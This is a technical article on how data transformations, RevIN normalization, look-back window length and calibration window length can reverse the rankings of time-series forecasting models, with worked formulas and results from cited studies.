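Take a median of 50 euros and an $s$ of 0.5, which put the mean at 56.7. Model A learns from raw prices with squared error and forecasts 56.7. Model B learns from log prices and forecasts 50. Both forecasts come from the correct distribution, and these are their expected errors:

| Model | Forecast | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (raw prices) | 56.7 | 22.4 | 30.2 |
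| B (log prices) | 50.0 | 21.7 | 30.9 |

B has the lower MAE, and A has the lower RMSE. Multiplying B's forecast by $e^{s^2/2}$ makes it 56.7 too, so the two models tie. A paper that uses logarithms and reports RMSE should state whether it includes this correction. Scaling and differencing don't need one, because they only add, subtract and multiply by constants, and a mean stays a mean under those operations.

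If the transformed price $\operatorname{asinh}((p-a)/b)$ is normal with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, applying the inverse transform to $m$ gives the median price, $a+b\sinh(m)$. The mean price is $a+b\,e^{s^2/2}\sinh(m)$. With $a=40$, $b=10$, $m=2$ and $s=0.5$, the median is 76.3 euros and the mean is 81.1 euros. When the median is below $a$, the mean is lower than the median.

Nasiadka and colleagues forecast German day-ahead prices over 736 days with a simple autoregressive model fitted on 728 days of data. On standardized data, the model had an RMSE of 8.29, compared with 7.86 for ARHNN, a method that fits the same equation only to past days resembling the day ahead. With asinh prices, the simple model's RMSE fell to 7.73, below ARHNN's, even though applying the plain inverse and scoring by RMSE should put the asinh at a slight disadvantage. However, they didn't rerun ARHNN with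 asinh prices, so the reversal comes from unequal treatment, and ARHNN might have been more accurate again with the same transformation. They took the asinh from earlier work that includes Uniejewski, Weron and Ziel's 2018 study of variance-stabilizing transformations for electricity prices.

### Reversible instance normalization

Standardization usually applies one mean and one standard deviation to the whole training set. Reversible instance normalization (RevIN) instead computes them for each look-back window separately, and it reverses the step on the forecast:

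$$\tilde x=\frac{x-\mu_x}{\sigma_x},\qquad \hat y=\sigma_x\,F(\tilde x)+\mu_x$$

Normalizing each window separately turns both 100, 110, 120 and 10, 11, 12 into −1, 0, 1. If the model then outputs 2, reversing the normalization gives forecasts of 130 and 13. The model can therefore use one learned pattern at any level, which helps when a series drifts away from the values in the training data.

RevIN's drawback is that it removes the level and scale from the model's input. Suppose a machine's output can't exceed 120. After the window 100, 110, 120 the right forecast is 120, but after 10, 11, 12 it may well be 13. The model receives the same input in both cases, so it can't be right in both. RevIN also does well only if the level and scale of the coming period are close to those of the window. The paper *Three-Stage Learning Unlocks Strong Performance in Simple Models for Long-Term Time Series*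 (2026) proposes removing only part of the window's level and scale, with a setting that runs from 0 (no RevIN) to 1 (standard RevIN).

For linear models, the restriction is easy to derive. Let the weights on the $L$ values in the window be $w_1,\dots,w_L$, with sum $W$. Subtracting the window's mean and adding it back gives the forecast

$$\mu_x+\sum_i w_i(x_i-\mu_x)=\sum_i\left(w_i+\frac{1-W}{L}\right)x_i.$$

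If the original weights add up to $W$, the new weights add up to $W+(1-W)=1$, so raising every past value by 10 raises the forecast by 10. This suits a series without a fixed level, but not one that returns to its average. For example, if the best forecast is half the last value plus 25, a last value of 70 should give a forecast of 60, and no set of weights that sum to one can reproduce this rule. *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models* (2024) works out how several forms of instance normalization restrict linear models.

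Reversible instance normalization (RevIN), which normalizes each input window separately, can lower error on one dataset and raise it on another. In *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026) trained PatchTST with different kinds of normalization and tested it on new dates and on customers or sensors absent from the training data. With 168 past values and a horizon of 24, RevIN cut the MSE on electricity consumption from 23.55 under standardization to 0.93, but raised it on road traffic from 6.51 to 7.30. The traffic series were already similar across sensors and over time, and normalizing each window made the training and test data differ more.

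The original RevIN also has two trainable parameters that rescale and shift the normalized window, but Berthelier's team found that they contribute almost nothing. Computing the training loss before denormalization mattered more, lowering the electricity MSE from 0.93 to 0.59. Two papers that both report using RevIN may compute the loss at different steps.

Fu and Yang (2025), in *Noise or Signal?*, got the opposite result on electricity consumption. Adding RevIN to DLinear raised its MSE at a horizon of 96 from 13.3 to 104.0. With a version of RevIN that uses the median and MAD instead of the mean and standard deviation, the MSE was 12.9. They attribute the increase to extreme outliers, which distort a window's mean and standard deviation.

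Data cleaning may explain part of the disagreement. Berthelier and colleagues removed customers with many missing values. They also removed windows in which the series is constant, because dividing by a standard deviation of zero makes the normalized values extremely large. The two teams also used different models and look-back windows, so their results don't isolate the cause. On other datasets, Fu and Yang found that RevIN helped or hurt depending on the series. At a horizon of 720, it cut DLinear's MSE from 0.340 to 0.222 on ETTh2 and raised it from 0.346 to 0.842 on exchange rates.

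Neither study compares several models, so neither can show a ranking reversal. In *NoRIN*, Zhang and Xiao (2026) ran six models with and without RevIN on five datasets. This table gives MSEs averaged over three training runs. ETTh2 and ETTm2 contain hourly and 15-minute readings from an electricity transformer.

| Dataset and horizon | Normalization | DLinear | PatchTST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates, 96 | none | 0.141 | 0.430 |
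| Exchange rates, 96 | RevIN | 0.125 | 0.098 |
| ETTh2, 336 | none | 0.571 | 0.528 |
| ETTh2, 336 | RevIN | 0.421 | 0.429 |
| ETTm2, 336 | none | 0.326 | 0.309 |
| ETTm2, 336 | RevIN | 0.282 | 0.293 |

On exchange rates, RevIN lowers PatchTST's error by 0.332 and DLinear's by 0.016, and PatchTST takes the lead. On the two electricity-transformer datasets, ETTh2 and ETTm2, RevIN helps DLinear more, and DLinear overtakes PatchTST by only about 0.01. Both models receive the same preprocessing in each comparison, so the reversals come from how each model interacts with RevIN, and which model benefits more depends on the data.

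Zhang and Xiao propose a curved normalization based on the asinh function, with two settings that control how strongly it compresses extreme values and corrects skewness. It beat RevIN in 83 of 90 comparisons. Part of this advantage may come from tuning, because they tuned the settings separately for each model, dataset and horizon, using 60 trials and the validation error, while RevIN has no such settings to tune. PatchTST and DLinear often did best with the strongest compression allowed, while Informer, an early transformer for long forecasts, did best with less.

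### Built-in and external preprocessing

Models react differently to the same preprocessing partly because some already have preprocessing steps built in, such as ARIMA's differencing or the trend and seasonal terms of exponential smoothing. Neural models also differ in this respect. According to *TimeRecipe* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2025), PatchTST and iTransformer normalize each window, Autoformer and DLinear separate out a trend, and Informer does neither.

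Adding a preprocessing step usually helps little if the model already does something similar. In *xPatch* (2024), RevIN lowered the MSE by 28.7% for a transformer called CARD, by 10.0% for PatchTST and by 8.7% for xPatch, a network that removes the trend itself. Recurrent networks, which process a series one step at a time, can gain a lot from RevIN. In *ProbTS* (2023), a recurrent network with RevIN beat PatchTST with RevIN at long horizons on the ETT data. But RevIN made the recurrent networks worse on road traffic data, and it brought no consistent gain at short horizons.

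Extra inputs can also reverse rankings. iTransformer's original code includes calendar features such as the time of day, while the original code of PatchTST, DLinear and Crossformer doesn't. Moretti and colleagues ran all of these models with and without these features. On electricity consumption, a plain transformer had a lower MSE than Crossformer with calendar features (0.136 vs. 0.139), but Crossformer had the lower MSE without them (0.141 vs. 0.155).

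A benchmark on raw data gives the right answer to someone deciding whether to use PatchTST, because RevIN comes with it. But it can't show whether PatchTST's attention layers are better than a plain feedforward network.

### Sixteen pipelines on 29,000 series

The largest study of this question is *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?*, by Padilha, de Mattos Neto and Cruz. They ran 11 models with 16 preprocessing pipelines on 29,000 series from the M4 forecasting competition, about 5.1 million experiments. Each pipeline applies a different subset of four steps, always in the same order: Box-Cox, seasonal differencing, first differencing and standardization. They trained the machine-learning models jointly on many series, as recent papers usually do, and scored the forecasts by MASE.

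The table compares each model's error on raw data with its error under the single pipeline that worked best for it across all series. Padilha and colleagues count the first six models as having built-in preprocessing. Theta is a statistical method that combines a trend line with exponential smoothing, and TimesNet is a neural network that detects repeating periods. Chronos-2 Synth is a foundation model that its developers trained only on artificial series, so it could not have already learned from the M4 data.

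| Model | Raw MASE | Raw rank | Best single pipeline | Best MASE | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 2.22 | 1 | none | 2.22 | 6 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.25 | 2 | standardization | 2.18 | 3 |
| Chronos-2 Synth | 2.29 | 3 | first differencing | 2.09 | 1 |
| ARIMA | 2.35 | 4 | first differencing, standardization | 2.20 | 4 |
| TimesNet | 2.65 | 5 | Box-Cox | 2.45 | 9 |
| PatchTST | 2.77 | 7 | Box-Cox | 2.48 | 10 |
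| XGBoost | 2.75 | 6 | first differencing, standardization | 2.16 | 2 |
| Linear regression | 2.87 | 8 | first differencing | 2.27 | 8 |
| N-BEATS | 4.65 | 9 | seasonal differencing, standardization | 2.53 | 11 |
| Feedforward network | 31.88 | 10 | first differencing, standardization | 2.21 | 5 |
| Informer | 106.75 | 11 | first differencing, standardization | 2.25 | 7 |

Theta gains nothing and falls from first place to sixth, while the feedforward network rises from tenth to fifth and XGBoost from sixth to second. Each model has its own pipeline here, but the order also changes when all models share one. With standardization alone, which many benchmarks use, PatchTST beats the feedforward network by 2.66 to 4.86, but adding first differencing puts the network ahead by 2.21 to 3.04.

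Whether a model has built-in preprocessing predicts much of how added preprocessing affects it. First differencing alone improved four of the five models without built-in preprocessing and worsened four of the six with it. The exceptions were N-BEATS, which lacks it but got worse, and ARIMA and Chronos-2 Synth, which have it but improved. Chronos-2 Synth with first differencing had the lowest error of all. The best pipeline also depended on the strength of the trend. When the trend was weak, most models did best with simple pipelines. When it was strong, XGBoost, N-BEATS and the other two networks without built-in preprocessing did best with Box-Cox, first differencing and standardization together.

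Padilha and colleagues conclude that benchmarks with a single simple pipeline favour models with built-in preprocessing. Their results support this for data that is raw or only standardized. The new ranking is much less certain, because the top eight models lie between 2.09 and 2.27 and the researchers used the test errors to pick each model's best pipeline.

The new order also depends on the error measure. By MAE, which gives more weight to series with large values, Theta ranks second on raw data and stays second when every model uses its best pipeline. The feedforward network rises only to seventh.

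The network's very large error on raw data comes mainly from joint training. When Padilha and colleagues trained a separate network for each series, its MASE on raw data was 2.94, and the best pipeline lowered it only to 2.58. PatchTST scored 2.27 on raw data, so the network never overtook it. XGBoost had the highest error of the ten models even with its best pipeline, at 2.73. Padilha and colleagues describe their main results as the same under joint and separate training. That holds for their finding that models without built-in preprocessing steps are more sensitive to preprocessing, but not for which models overtake others.

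Quarterly series make up 24,000 of the 29,000 series, and for these the models receive only the last four values. The ranking therefore mostly reflects short quarterly series and could differ on a benchmark of hourly data.

Some pipelines produced enormous errors. N-BEATS reached a MASE of about $10^{24}$ with Box-Cox and first differencing, and linear regression reached $10^{37}$ with seasonal differencing added. Many M4 series are not seasonal, so seasonal differencing only adds noise to them, and undoing a logarithm magnifies the resulting errors. If a model overestimates every change in the logarithm by 1, its forecast is $e^8$, or about 3,000, times too high after eight quarters. After 48 hours, the horizon for the hourly series, the factor is about $10^{21}$. A few such forecasts are enough to dominate the average error over 29,000 series.

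### Choosing a pipeline for each series

In the experiment's main result, choosing the best pipeline for each series separately improves the models by 27% to 87%. Padilha and colleagues made this oracle selection after seeing each pipeline's test error, which no forecaster can do, so the figures are an upper bound on what per-series selection could achieve.

An oracle also favours erratic models. Suppose the choice of pipeline makes no real difference on some series, and a model's 16 errors vary around 2.0 by chance alone. By the formula for the best of $n$ trials, the lowest error is on average 1.77 standard deviations below the mean. This gives an oracle error of 1.82 for a steady model with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 1.12 for an erratic model with a standard deviation of 0.5. The erratic model appears to improve by 44%, but a forecaster could never achieve that gain.

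N-BEATS ranks last when each model uses its best single pipeline, but with the oracle it ties with the feedforward network for first place at 1.13. Informer follows at 1.14, and linear regression comes last at 1.48. Linear regression has fewer chances than the others to benefit from luck, because standardization doesn't change its error. Its 16 pipelines therefore amount to eight, which reduces the expected gain from luck from 1.77 standard deviations to 1.42.

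The size of the gains also depends on the averaging method. The feedforward network's mean MASE falls from 31.88 to 1.13, a drop of 96%, but its average gain per series is 59%. The very high mean on raw data comes from a minority of series with huge errors.

Part of the improvement is probably real, because series with strong trends need different treatment from series without them. The experiment can't separate this part from luck, because the researchers didn't choose each pipeline on validation data and then measure the error on later data. They warn that the results are not an optimized leaderboard, because they didn't tune the machine-learning models' hyperparameters. Tuning could change which pipeline suits a model best.

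Fu and Yang's study shows how a rule that uses only past data can fail. For each dataset, they measured how often the series changed abruptly near the end of the look-back window. If such changes were frequent, their rule selected RevIN, and otherwise it selected a version based on the median and the MAD. Electricity consumption had the highest possible score on this measure, so the rule selected RevIN, and DLinear's MSE rose to 127.7, compared with 13.3 without normalization. Across all their tests, the rule had the worst average rank of five options, and always using the simplest median-based version had the best. They then reversed the rule and got the lowest error on a sample of the electricity data, but they already knew which choice had failed there.

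## How the look-back window reverses rankings

The look-back window is the stretch of recent values a model receives for each forecast. It is a hyperparameter, like the learning rate, but it also limits which data the model can use. Many benchmarks give every model the same window, usually 96 steps. This limit hurts some models much more than others, so changing the window can change the ranking.

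### What a longer window adds and costs

A longer window can include a seasonal cycle that a shorter one misses. Suppose hourly electricity demand is 100 on weekdays and 60 at weekends, and a model receives the last 96 hours. At the end of both Thursday and Friday, it receives four days of 100, but the next day's demand is 100 in the first case and 60 in the second. Without calendar inputs, the model can't forecast both correctly. With 168 hours, a full week, it can repeat the value from seven days earlier. A longer window also makes it easier to tell a slow trend from a few unusual days.

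The same number of steps can cover different spans of time, so 96 steps are four days of hourly data but only 16 hours of the Weather dataset's ten-minute readings.

The cost is more parameters. A linear forecaster computes each of $H$ future values as a weighted sum of $L$ past values plus a constant, so it has $H(L+1)$ parameters:

| Look-back window | Horizon 96 | Horizon 720 |
|---|---|---|
| 96 steps | 9,312 | 69,840 |
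| 720 steps | 69,216 | 519,120 |

Every extra parameter adds estimation noise. Let $V(L)$ be the expected squared error of the best possible linear forecast from $L$ past values. It can't rise as $L$ grows, because the extra weights could always be zero. But if a forecaster estimates the weights by least squares from $N$ independent examples, the expected squared error on new data is roughly

$$V(L)\left(1+\frac{L+1}{N}\right).$$

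Suppose $V$, the error a model would reach with unlimited training data, is 0.400 for a 96-step window and 0.380 for a 720-step window. With 5,000 training examples, the 96-step window has the lower error, 0.408 compared with 0.435, but with 50,000 examples the 720-step window does, at 0.385 compared with 0.401.

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Law for Time Series Forecasting*, derived a similar trade-off for neural networks. They then trained models on different fractions of several datasets and found that the best window grew with the amount of training data. The best window also depended on the series. For the same linear model, it was under 30 steps on exchange rates and over 300 on ETTh1, even when the model was trained on only 11% of the ETTh1 training data.

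Lengthening the look-back window adds fewer parameters to a model that shares weights. SparseTSF, a small linear model, forecasts each hour of the day from past values at that hour and uses the same weights for all 24 hours. According to the code audit by Ait Yahia and colleagues, it needs 925 parameters to map 720 past values to 720 future ones. CycleNet-Linear, which subtracts a learned cycle and applies an ordinary linear map to the rest, needs 519,288. On ETTh1, CycleNet-Linear has its lowest error with a 336-step window, while SparseTSF's error is still falling at 720 steps.

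### How 96 steps became the standard

Zeng and colleagues found in 2022 that most transformers of the time didn't forecast better with longer look-back windows, and some did worse, so a short window did those models little harm. Zeng and colleagues' own model, DLinear, used a window of 336 steps.

Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues (2025), in *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets*, trace how later studies chose their look-back windows. The PatchTST study used 336 or 512 steps and also tuned its rivals' windows. iTransformer then popularised a fixed window of 96, and many later papers kept it for convenience, to save computing time or to match earlier benchmarks. The IRPA study tried windows of 480 to 3,600 steps for its own model and left every rival at 96.

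This convention hurts linear models most. SparseTSF, like DLinear on Weather, gains from a longer window. Its average MSE on road traffic falls from 0.635 at 96 steps to 0.429 at 336 and 0.405 at 720, a total drop of 36%. Traffic has a weekly cycle, which is longer than a 96-hour window.

The effect of longer windows on newer transformers varies by model and paper. In *Time-TK* (2026), iTransformer lost accuracy as the window grew while PatchTST stayed stable. On two of the electricity-transformer datasets in *RI-Loss* (2025), iTransformer and DLinear gained more from longer windows than the third model tested.

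Researchers now often give each model its own window. *LETS Forecast* (2025) uses the best of 96, 192, 336 and 512 steps for each model. This removes the handicap of a fixed window, but choosing the window by test error favours models whose error varies more from window to window, as the oracle selection of pipelines did.

### Six model families with tuned windows

Datasets like Electricity contain many series, which researchers call channels. A channel-independent model forecasts each series from its own past only, using the same function for all of them. A channel-dependent model can use every series to forecast each one, which gives it more information but many more parameters to estimate. For Electricity's 321 customers, an unrestricted linear map from the past 96 values of every series to the next 96 would need about 950 million weights. The channel-independent version has 9,312 parameters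 and can learn them from all 321 histories.

Abdelmalak and colleagues compared channel-independent and channel-dependent models across six model families. They ran PatchTST, Crossformer, TimeMixer and TSMixer (which alternates small networks across time and across series) in both versions, DLinear only as a channel-independent model, and iTransformer only as a channel-dependent one. For each model, dataset and horizon, they ran 20 trials of Bayesian search, which also chose a look-back window of 96, 192, 336, 512 or 720 steps. They selected configurations by validation MSE and averaged the results over five random seeds.

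They used seven standard datasets and six simulated chaotic systems, such as a double pendulum, in which the equations link the variables. The table counts the datasets on which each version had the lower MSE:

| Model | Standard: independent | Standard: dependent | Chaotic: independent | Chaotic: dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | 6 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| TSMixer | 7 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Crossformer | 4 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
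| TimeMixer | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 21 | 7 | 6 | 18 |

The overall ranking reversed too. On the standard datasets, channel-independent PatchTST had the best average rank of the ten versions, 2.14, and channel-dependent Crossformer had the worst, 8.14. On the chaotic systems, channel-dependent Crossformer had the best average rank, 1.50, and DLinear had the worst, 9.83.

The searches for channel-independent models chose a look-back window of 96 steps only 11% of the time, while those for channel-dependent models chose 96 or 192 steps in 55% of cases. A fixed window of 96 therefore puts channel-independent models at a disadvantage. The choice of window can also change the ranking of models of the same type. Among channel-dependent models, Crossformer beat TimeMixer on Weather at a horizon of 96 when both used 96 steps but lost to it when both used 336, even with the other hyperparameters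 tuned separately for each window.

The paper's average errors give a count of 22 to 6 on the standard datasets, not 21 to 7. In three of those comparisons, all on Traffic, one version lost by default because it ran out of memory. Without those three, the count is 21 to 4, which strengthens the main finding.

DLinear's result on Weather looks like a failed hyperparameter search. Its MSE is 0.374 at a horizon of 96 but only 0.210 at 192, although the longer horizon should be harder. With the 0.168 that Brigato's team reached at horizon 96, DLinear would rise from ninth to fourth of the ten versions. Abdelmalak and colleagues used 20 trials to search learning rates, widths, up to ten layers and dropout as well as the window, which left only about four trials for each window.

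### Why mixing series helped only on the simulated systems

Abdelmalak and colleagues explain the difference with Granger causality, a test of whether one series helps to predict another. The test fits two linear regressions for a series. The first uses only its own last $L$ values, and the second adds the last $L$ values of another series. If the sums of squared errors are $S_1$ and $S_2$, the test statistic is

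$$F=\frac{(S_1-S_2)/L}{S_2/(N-k)},$$

where $N$ is the number of observations and $k$ the number of parameters in the second regression. If the other series is useless, $F$ is around 1. A large $F$ means that it improves the forecast by more than chance would. The test measures only predictive value, so it doesn't show that one series physically causes another.

| Past values used | Standard: average $F$ | Standard: significant pairs | Chaotic: average $F$ | Chaotic: significant pairs |
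|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.46 | 61% | 335.21 | 73% |
| 96 | 1.40 | 45% | 88.50 | 68% |
| 192 | 1.23 | 27% | 35.29 | 63% |

On the standard datasets, the other series add very little once the regression includes 192 past values of the target series. This fits the finding that channel-independent models with long windows do well there. However, the test gets weaker as the window length $L$ grows. It uses the first 1,000 time steps, so with 192 past values the larger regression estimates 385 coefficients from about 800 observations. Part of the decline in the other series' measured contribution would appear even if the links between the series were equally useful at every window length.

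The chaotic systems are also unusually favourable for mixing series, because exact equations tie the variables together. Abdelmalak and colleagues ran the test on 40 datasets from the large public Monash archive, and only six had an average $F$ above 10. They leave open whether the advantage carries over to noisy real-world data such as financial markets.

### When tuning the window gains little

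Abdelmalak and colleagues recommend always tuning the window. Ait Yahia's team averaged the published results of CycleNet-Linear over five seeds and four horizons, which shows how much this gains:

| Dataset | 96 steps | 336 steps | 720 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.433 | 0.416 | 0.430 |
| ETTm1 | 0.386 | 0.355 | 0.355 |
| Weather | 0.255 | 0.242 | 0.238 |
| Electricity | 0.170 | 0.158 | 0.157 |
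| Traffic | 0.486 | 0.421 | 0.406 |

Lengthening the look-back window from 96 to 336 steps lowers this model's error on all five datasets. Going from 336 to 720 changes the error by 0.004 or less on three of the five, and increases it on ETTh1. With the window fixed at 336, the error would be at most 0.015 above its lowest value on any dataset.

Other experiments show the same levelling off. In *A Unified Frequency Domain Decomposition Framework* (2025), the MSE on Weather fell from 0.245 at 96 steps to 0.224 at 512, with little gain after 384. *Beyond Model Ranking* (2025) reports errors on ETTm1 of 0.371, 0.384, 0.366 and 0.360 for windows of 336, 720, 1,024 and 2,048 steps, so a window six times as long reduced the error by only 3%. Researchers who replicated the M4 competition also found that tuning the window rarely helped.

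A 336-step window doesn't suit every dataset, though. *Generalizing Multi-Scale Time-Series Modeling with a Single Operator* (2026) tested PatchTST with seven windows from 24 to 720 steps, and the best was 336 on Weather but 48 on exchange rates. The effect of window length also depends on the forecast horizon. In *Learning to Difference* (2026), lengthening the window from 48 to 720 steps improved 720-step forecasts far more than 96-step forecasts.

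Even so, small gains can decide close rankings. Ait Yahia's team reproduces a comparison in which every model uses 720 steps, and five of the six models have average errors between 0.403 and 0.420 on ETTh1. CycleNet-Linear's error on the same dataset changes by 0.014 between 336 and 720 steps, which is almost as large as that range. Tuning the window therefore matters more for claims that one model narrowly beats another than for a forecaster who only needs a good model.

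Researchers sometimes treat a model's improvement with a longer look-back window as a sign of quality. In *TA-SparseMG* (2026), lengthening the window from 96 to 720 steps cut the average MSE by 19%, from 0.354 to 0.287, and the paper presents such steady improvement as an indicator of modelling capacity. Shi and colleagues reject that inference. A model that is already accurate with 96 steps may gain nothing from 720 and still have the lowest error. They recommend comparing each model at its own best window.

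### The cost in memory and computing time

Attention compares pairs of segments, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of segments. If PatchTST starts a new segment every eight steps, a window of 96 gives about 12 segments and a window of 720 about 90, so the longer window requires about 56 times as many comparisons. The channel-dependent version in Abdelmalak's experiment, which compares segments across all series, ran out of memory on Traffic. That dataset has 862 series, so a window of 720 would give about 78,000 segments and 6 billion comparisons for a single example.

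Such limits can decide a ranking. *TSPP*, a benchmarking framework (Baczek, Zhylko and colleagues, 2023), fixes one window for each dataset, such as 168 hours for electricity, and gives every model the same number of computing hours for tuning. If the search also chose the window, each trial with a long window would use more of those hours, leaving time to test fewer configurations of slow models.

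### Context length in foundation models

For foundation models, researchers usually call the look-back window the context. Users can change its length without retraining, but developers choose the length used in training, which is 2,048 steps for Chronos-Bolt, 8,192 for Chronos-2 and 16,256 for TimesFM-2.5.

In *Time Series Foundation Models on the Edge*, Pichler, Podest and colleagues (2026) tested nine foundation models on ten tasks whose series have more than 50,000 past values. They removed the software limits on context where they could and gave the models increasingly long histories. Extending the history past the length a model was trained on did not improve any model's average accuracy. Only TiRex-2 kept its accuracy when it received the whole series. The other eight got worse, and the Chronos models fell behind a seasonal naive forecast.

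Chronos-2 ranks above TiRex-2 on the full benchmark, with a skill score of 47.3 against 45.5 (higher is better), but TiRex-2 is well ahead on the ten long tasks drawn from it when the models use the whole history. However, Pichler and several colleagues work at NXAI, whose researchers developed TiRex-2, and a user of Chronos-2 would normally cut the history to the length the model was trained on.

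A longer context can also leave a ranking unchanged. *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026) increased the context for day-ahead solar forecasts from 6 to 24 hours. The normalized MAE fell from 4.28% to 3.71% for TimesFM, from 4.36% to 3.78% for Chronos-Bolt and from 4.58% to 4.03% for Moirai. All three improved by similar amounts, 0.55 to 0.58 percentage points, so their order stayed the same.

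Long contexts still matter for slow cycles. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) shows an example in which a model with 2,048 steps of context can miss a repeating pattern that a model with 8,192 steps captures. On hourly data, 2,048 steps cover about 12 weeks and 8,192 cover 341 days, so neither contains a full yearly cycle.

Some foundation models can't take as much context as others. *FlexCast* (2026) gave two models 3,072 steps and a third, Sundial, 2,880, the most it supports. Giving all three 2,880 would equalize the input but might reduce the accuracy of the other two.

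## How the length of the calibration window reverses rankings

A longer calibration window gives a model more examples to learn from, unlike a longer look-back window, which gives it more inputs for each forecast. The extra examples make the estimated parameters more precise, which helps models with many parameters most. But a longer calibration window also includes older data, which may no longer resemble the present. Models differ in how much the extra examples improve their forecasts and how much the older data worsen them, so changing the window's length can reverse a ranking.

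### Estimation noise against bias

Suppose a series is a linear function of some inputs plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Even a forecaster who knew the true coefficients would have an expected squared error of $\sigma^2$. Anything above that is excess error, and part of it comes from estimating the coefficients.

If a forecaster estimates $k$ coefficients by least squares from $w$ days of inputs $X$, the coefficient errors have the covariance matrix $\sigma^2(X'X)^{-1}$. These errors add $\sigma^2x'(X'X)^{-1}x$ to the expected squared error of the forecast for tomorrow's inputs $x$. In a long window, $X'X$ is close to $wS$, where $S$ is the average of $xx'$ over many days. The average of $x'S^{-1}x$ is exactly $k$, so the estimation noise adds about $k\sigma^2/w$ on average.

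A model that leaves out relevant inputs also has a squared bias, $b^2$, which no amount of data removes. Its total excess error is

$$b^2+\frac{k\sigma^2}{w}.$$

Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, give a simple example. A series fluctuates around a fixed mean $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$. One model always forecasts zero, which adds $\mu^2$ to its expected squared error. The other forecasts the average of the last $w$ values, which adds $\sigma^2/w$. The two tie only if $w=\sigma^2/\mu^2$. With $\sigma^2=100$ and $\mu=1$, the zero forecast wins with any window shorter than 100 days and loses with any longer one.

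The same thing happens with larger models. Let model A have 8 coefficients and a squared bias of 5, and let model B have 40 coefficients and no bias. With $\sigma^2=100$, these are their excess errors:

| Calibration window (days) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9.0 | 20.0 |
| 400 | 7.0 | 10.0 |
| 640 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| 2,000 | 5.4 | 2.0 |

The models tie where the extra estimation noise of B equals the bias of A:

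$$w^*=\frac{(k_B-k_A)\,\sigma^2}{b_A^2-b_B^2}=\frac{32\times100}{5}=640.$$

On a series with twice the noise variance, the crossing moves to 1,280 days. Two studies that both use 1,000 days could therefore rank the same pair of models differently if one covers a calm market and the other a noisy one. The differences look smaller in a results table because most of the total error is unavoidable noise. With 200 days, A's RMSE is 10.4 and B's is 11.0, and with 2,000 days A's is 10.3 and B's is 10.1.

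The formula understates the noise when the window is short relative to the number of coefficients. If the inputs are normally distributed with mean zero, the exact term is $k\sigma^2/(w-k-1)$, which raises B's excess error at 200 days from 20 to 25 and moves the crossing to about 690. The formula also applies only to least squares. Lasso shrinks its coefficients and sets many to zero, so a Lasso model with 247 inputs usually has much less estimation noise than the formula gives for $k=247$.

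### Structural breaks

In the example so far, a longer window always lowers both models' errors. That stops being true if the process behind the data changes, which econometricians call a structural break.

Suppose the mean of a series shifted by $\delta$ exactly $n$ days ago, and a forecaster estimates it by averaging the last $w$ days. If $w$ is larger than $n$, a share $1-n/w$ of the window comes from before the shift, and it pulls the average away from the new mean by $\delta(1-n/w)$. The excess error is therefore

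$$\frac{\sigma^2}{w}+\delta^2\left(1-\frac{n}{w}\right)^2\quad\text{for } w\ge n,$$

and just $\sigma^2/w$ for shorter windows. This table gives the result for a shift 50 days ago, again with $\sigma^2=100$:

| Calibration window (days) | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 | Shift of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 50 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 67 | 1.56 | 1.75 | 3.10 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 2.00 | 7.25 |
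| 200 | 1.06 | 2.75 | 14.56 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 3.71 | 22.66 |

The obvious choice is a window of 50 days, which contains all the data since the shift and nothing older. But for a shift of 2, a window of 67 days is better. Adding a few older days lowers the variance at once, while the bias they cause is tiny at first, because it enters the error as a square. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, proved this for regression models in general. Minimising the formula above gives their result for a simple mean, in which the best share of pre-break data is

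$$a^*=\frac{\sigma^2}{2n\delta^2},$$

and the best window is $n/(1-a^*)$. For a shift of 2, $a^*$ is 0.25 and the best window is 67 days. For a shift of 5 it's 52 days. For a shift of 1, $a^*$ reaches 1, which means that the forecaster should use all the history there is. The best share is larger when the shift is small or recent, or when the series has become noisier since. If the old data were much noisier than the new, it can be best to drop them entirely.

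A model that always forecasts the average of the last 30 days has no calibration window, only a look-back window, so its excess error is 3.33 in every row. After a shift of 2, the estimated mean ranks below this model with a calibration window of 25 days, above it with windows from 50 to 200 days, and below it again with 1,000 days.

The best window also differs between models. In a regression, estimation noise grows with the number of coefficients, $k$, and so does the best share of old data. That share is roughly $k\sigma^2/(2n\delta^2)$, where $\delta$ is now the amount by which the break changes the forecast. With a $\delta$ of 5, the best window is 52 days for a model with one coefficient and 74 days for a model with eight.

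### Rolling and expanding windows

As the forecast origin moves through the test period, a rolling calibration window keeps the same length, while an expanding window, which econometricians also call recursive, keeps all the history. The ranking from an expanding window therefore averages over many window lengths. In the example with 8 and 40 coefficients, a rolling window of 400 days gives model A a lower excess error than model B, 7.0 against 10.0. If the window instead expands from 400 to 1,000 days during the test, B narrowly wins, with an average of 6.11 against 6.22 for A. If the test period were short enough, A would win because the window would not grow as long.

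Expanding windows are best when nothing changes and can be very poor when something does. Pesaran and Timmermann measured both cases in simulations with 5,000 runs each. Their series depended on its own previous value and on one other variable. They compared the full history with two alternatives. One uses only the data after an estimated break. The other, cross-validation, sets aside the last quarter of the sample, tries each possible starting date for the window, and keeps the one with the lowest error on that quarter. These are the MSEs for 100 observations with the break halfway, relative to using the full history:

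| What changes | Data after the estimated break | Cross-validated window |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.017 | 1.032 |
| Effect of the previous value falls from 0.9 to 0.5 | 0.486 | 0.469 |
| Standard deviation of the noise rises from 1 to 4 | 1.104 | 1.033 |

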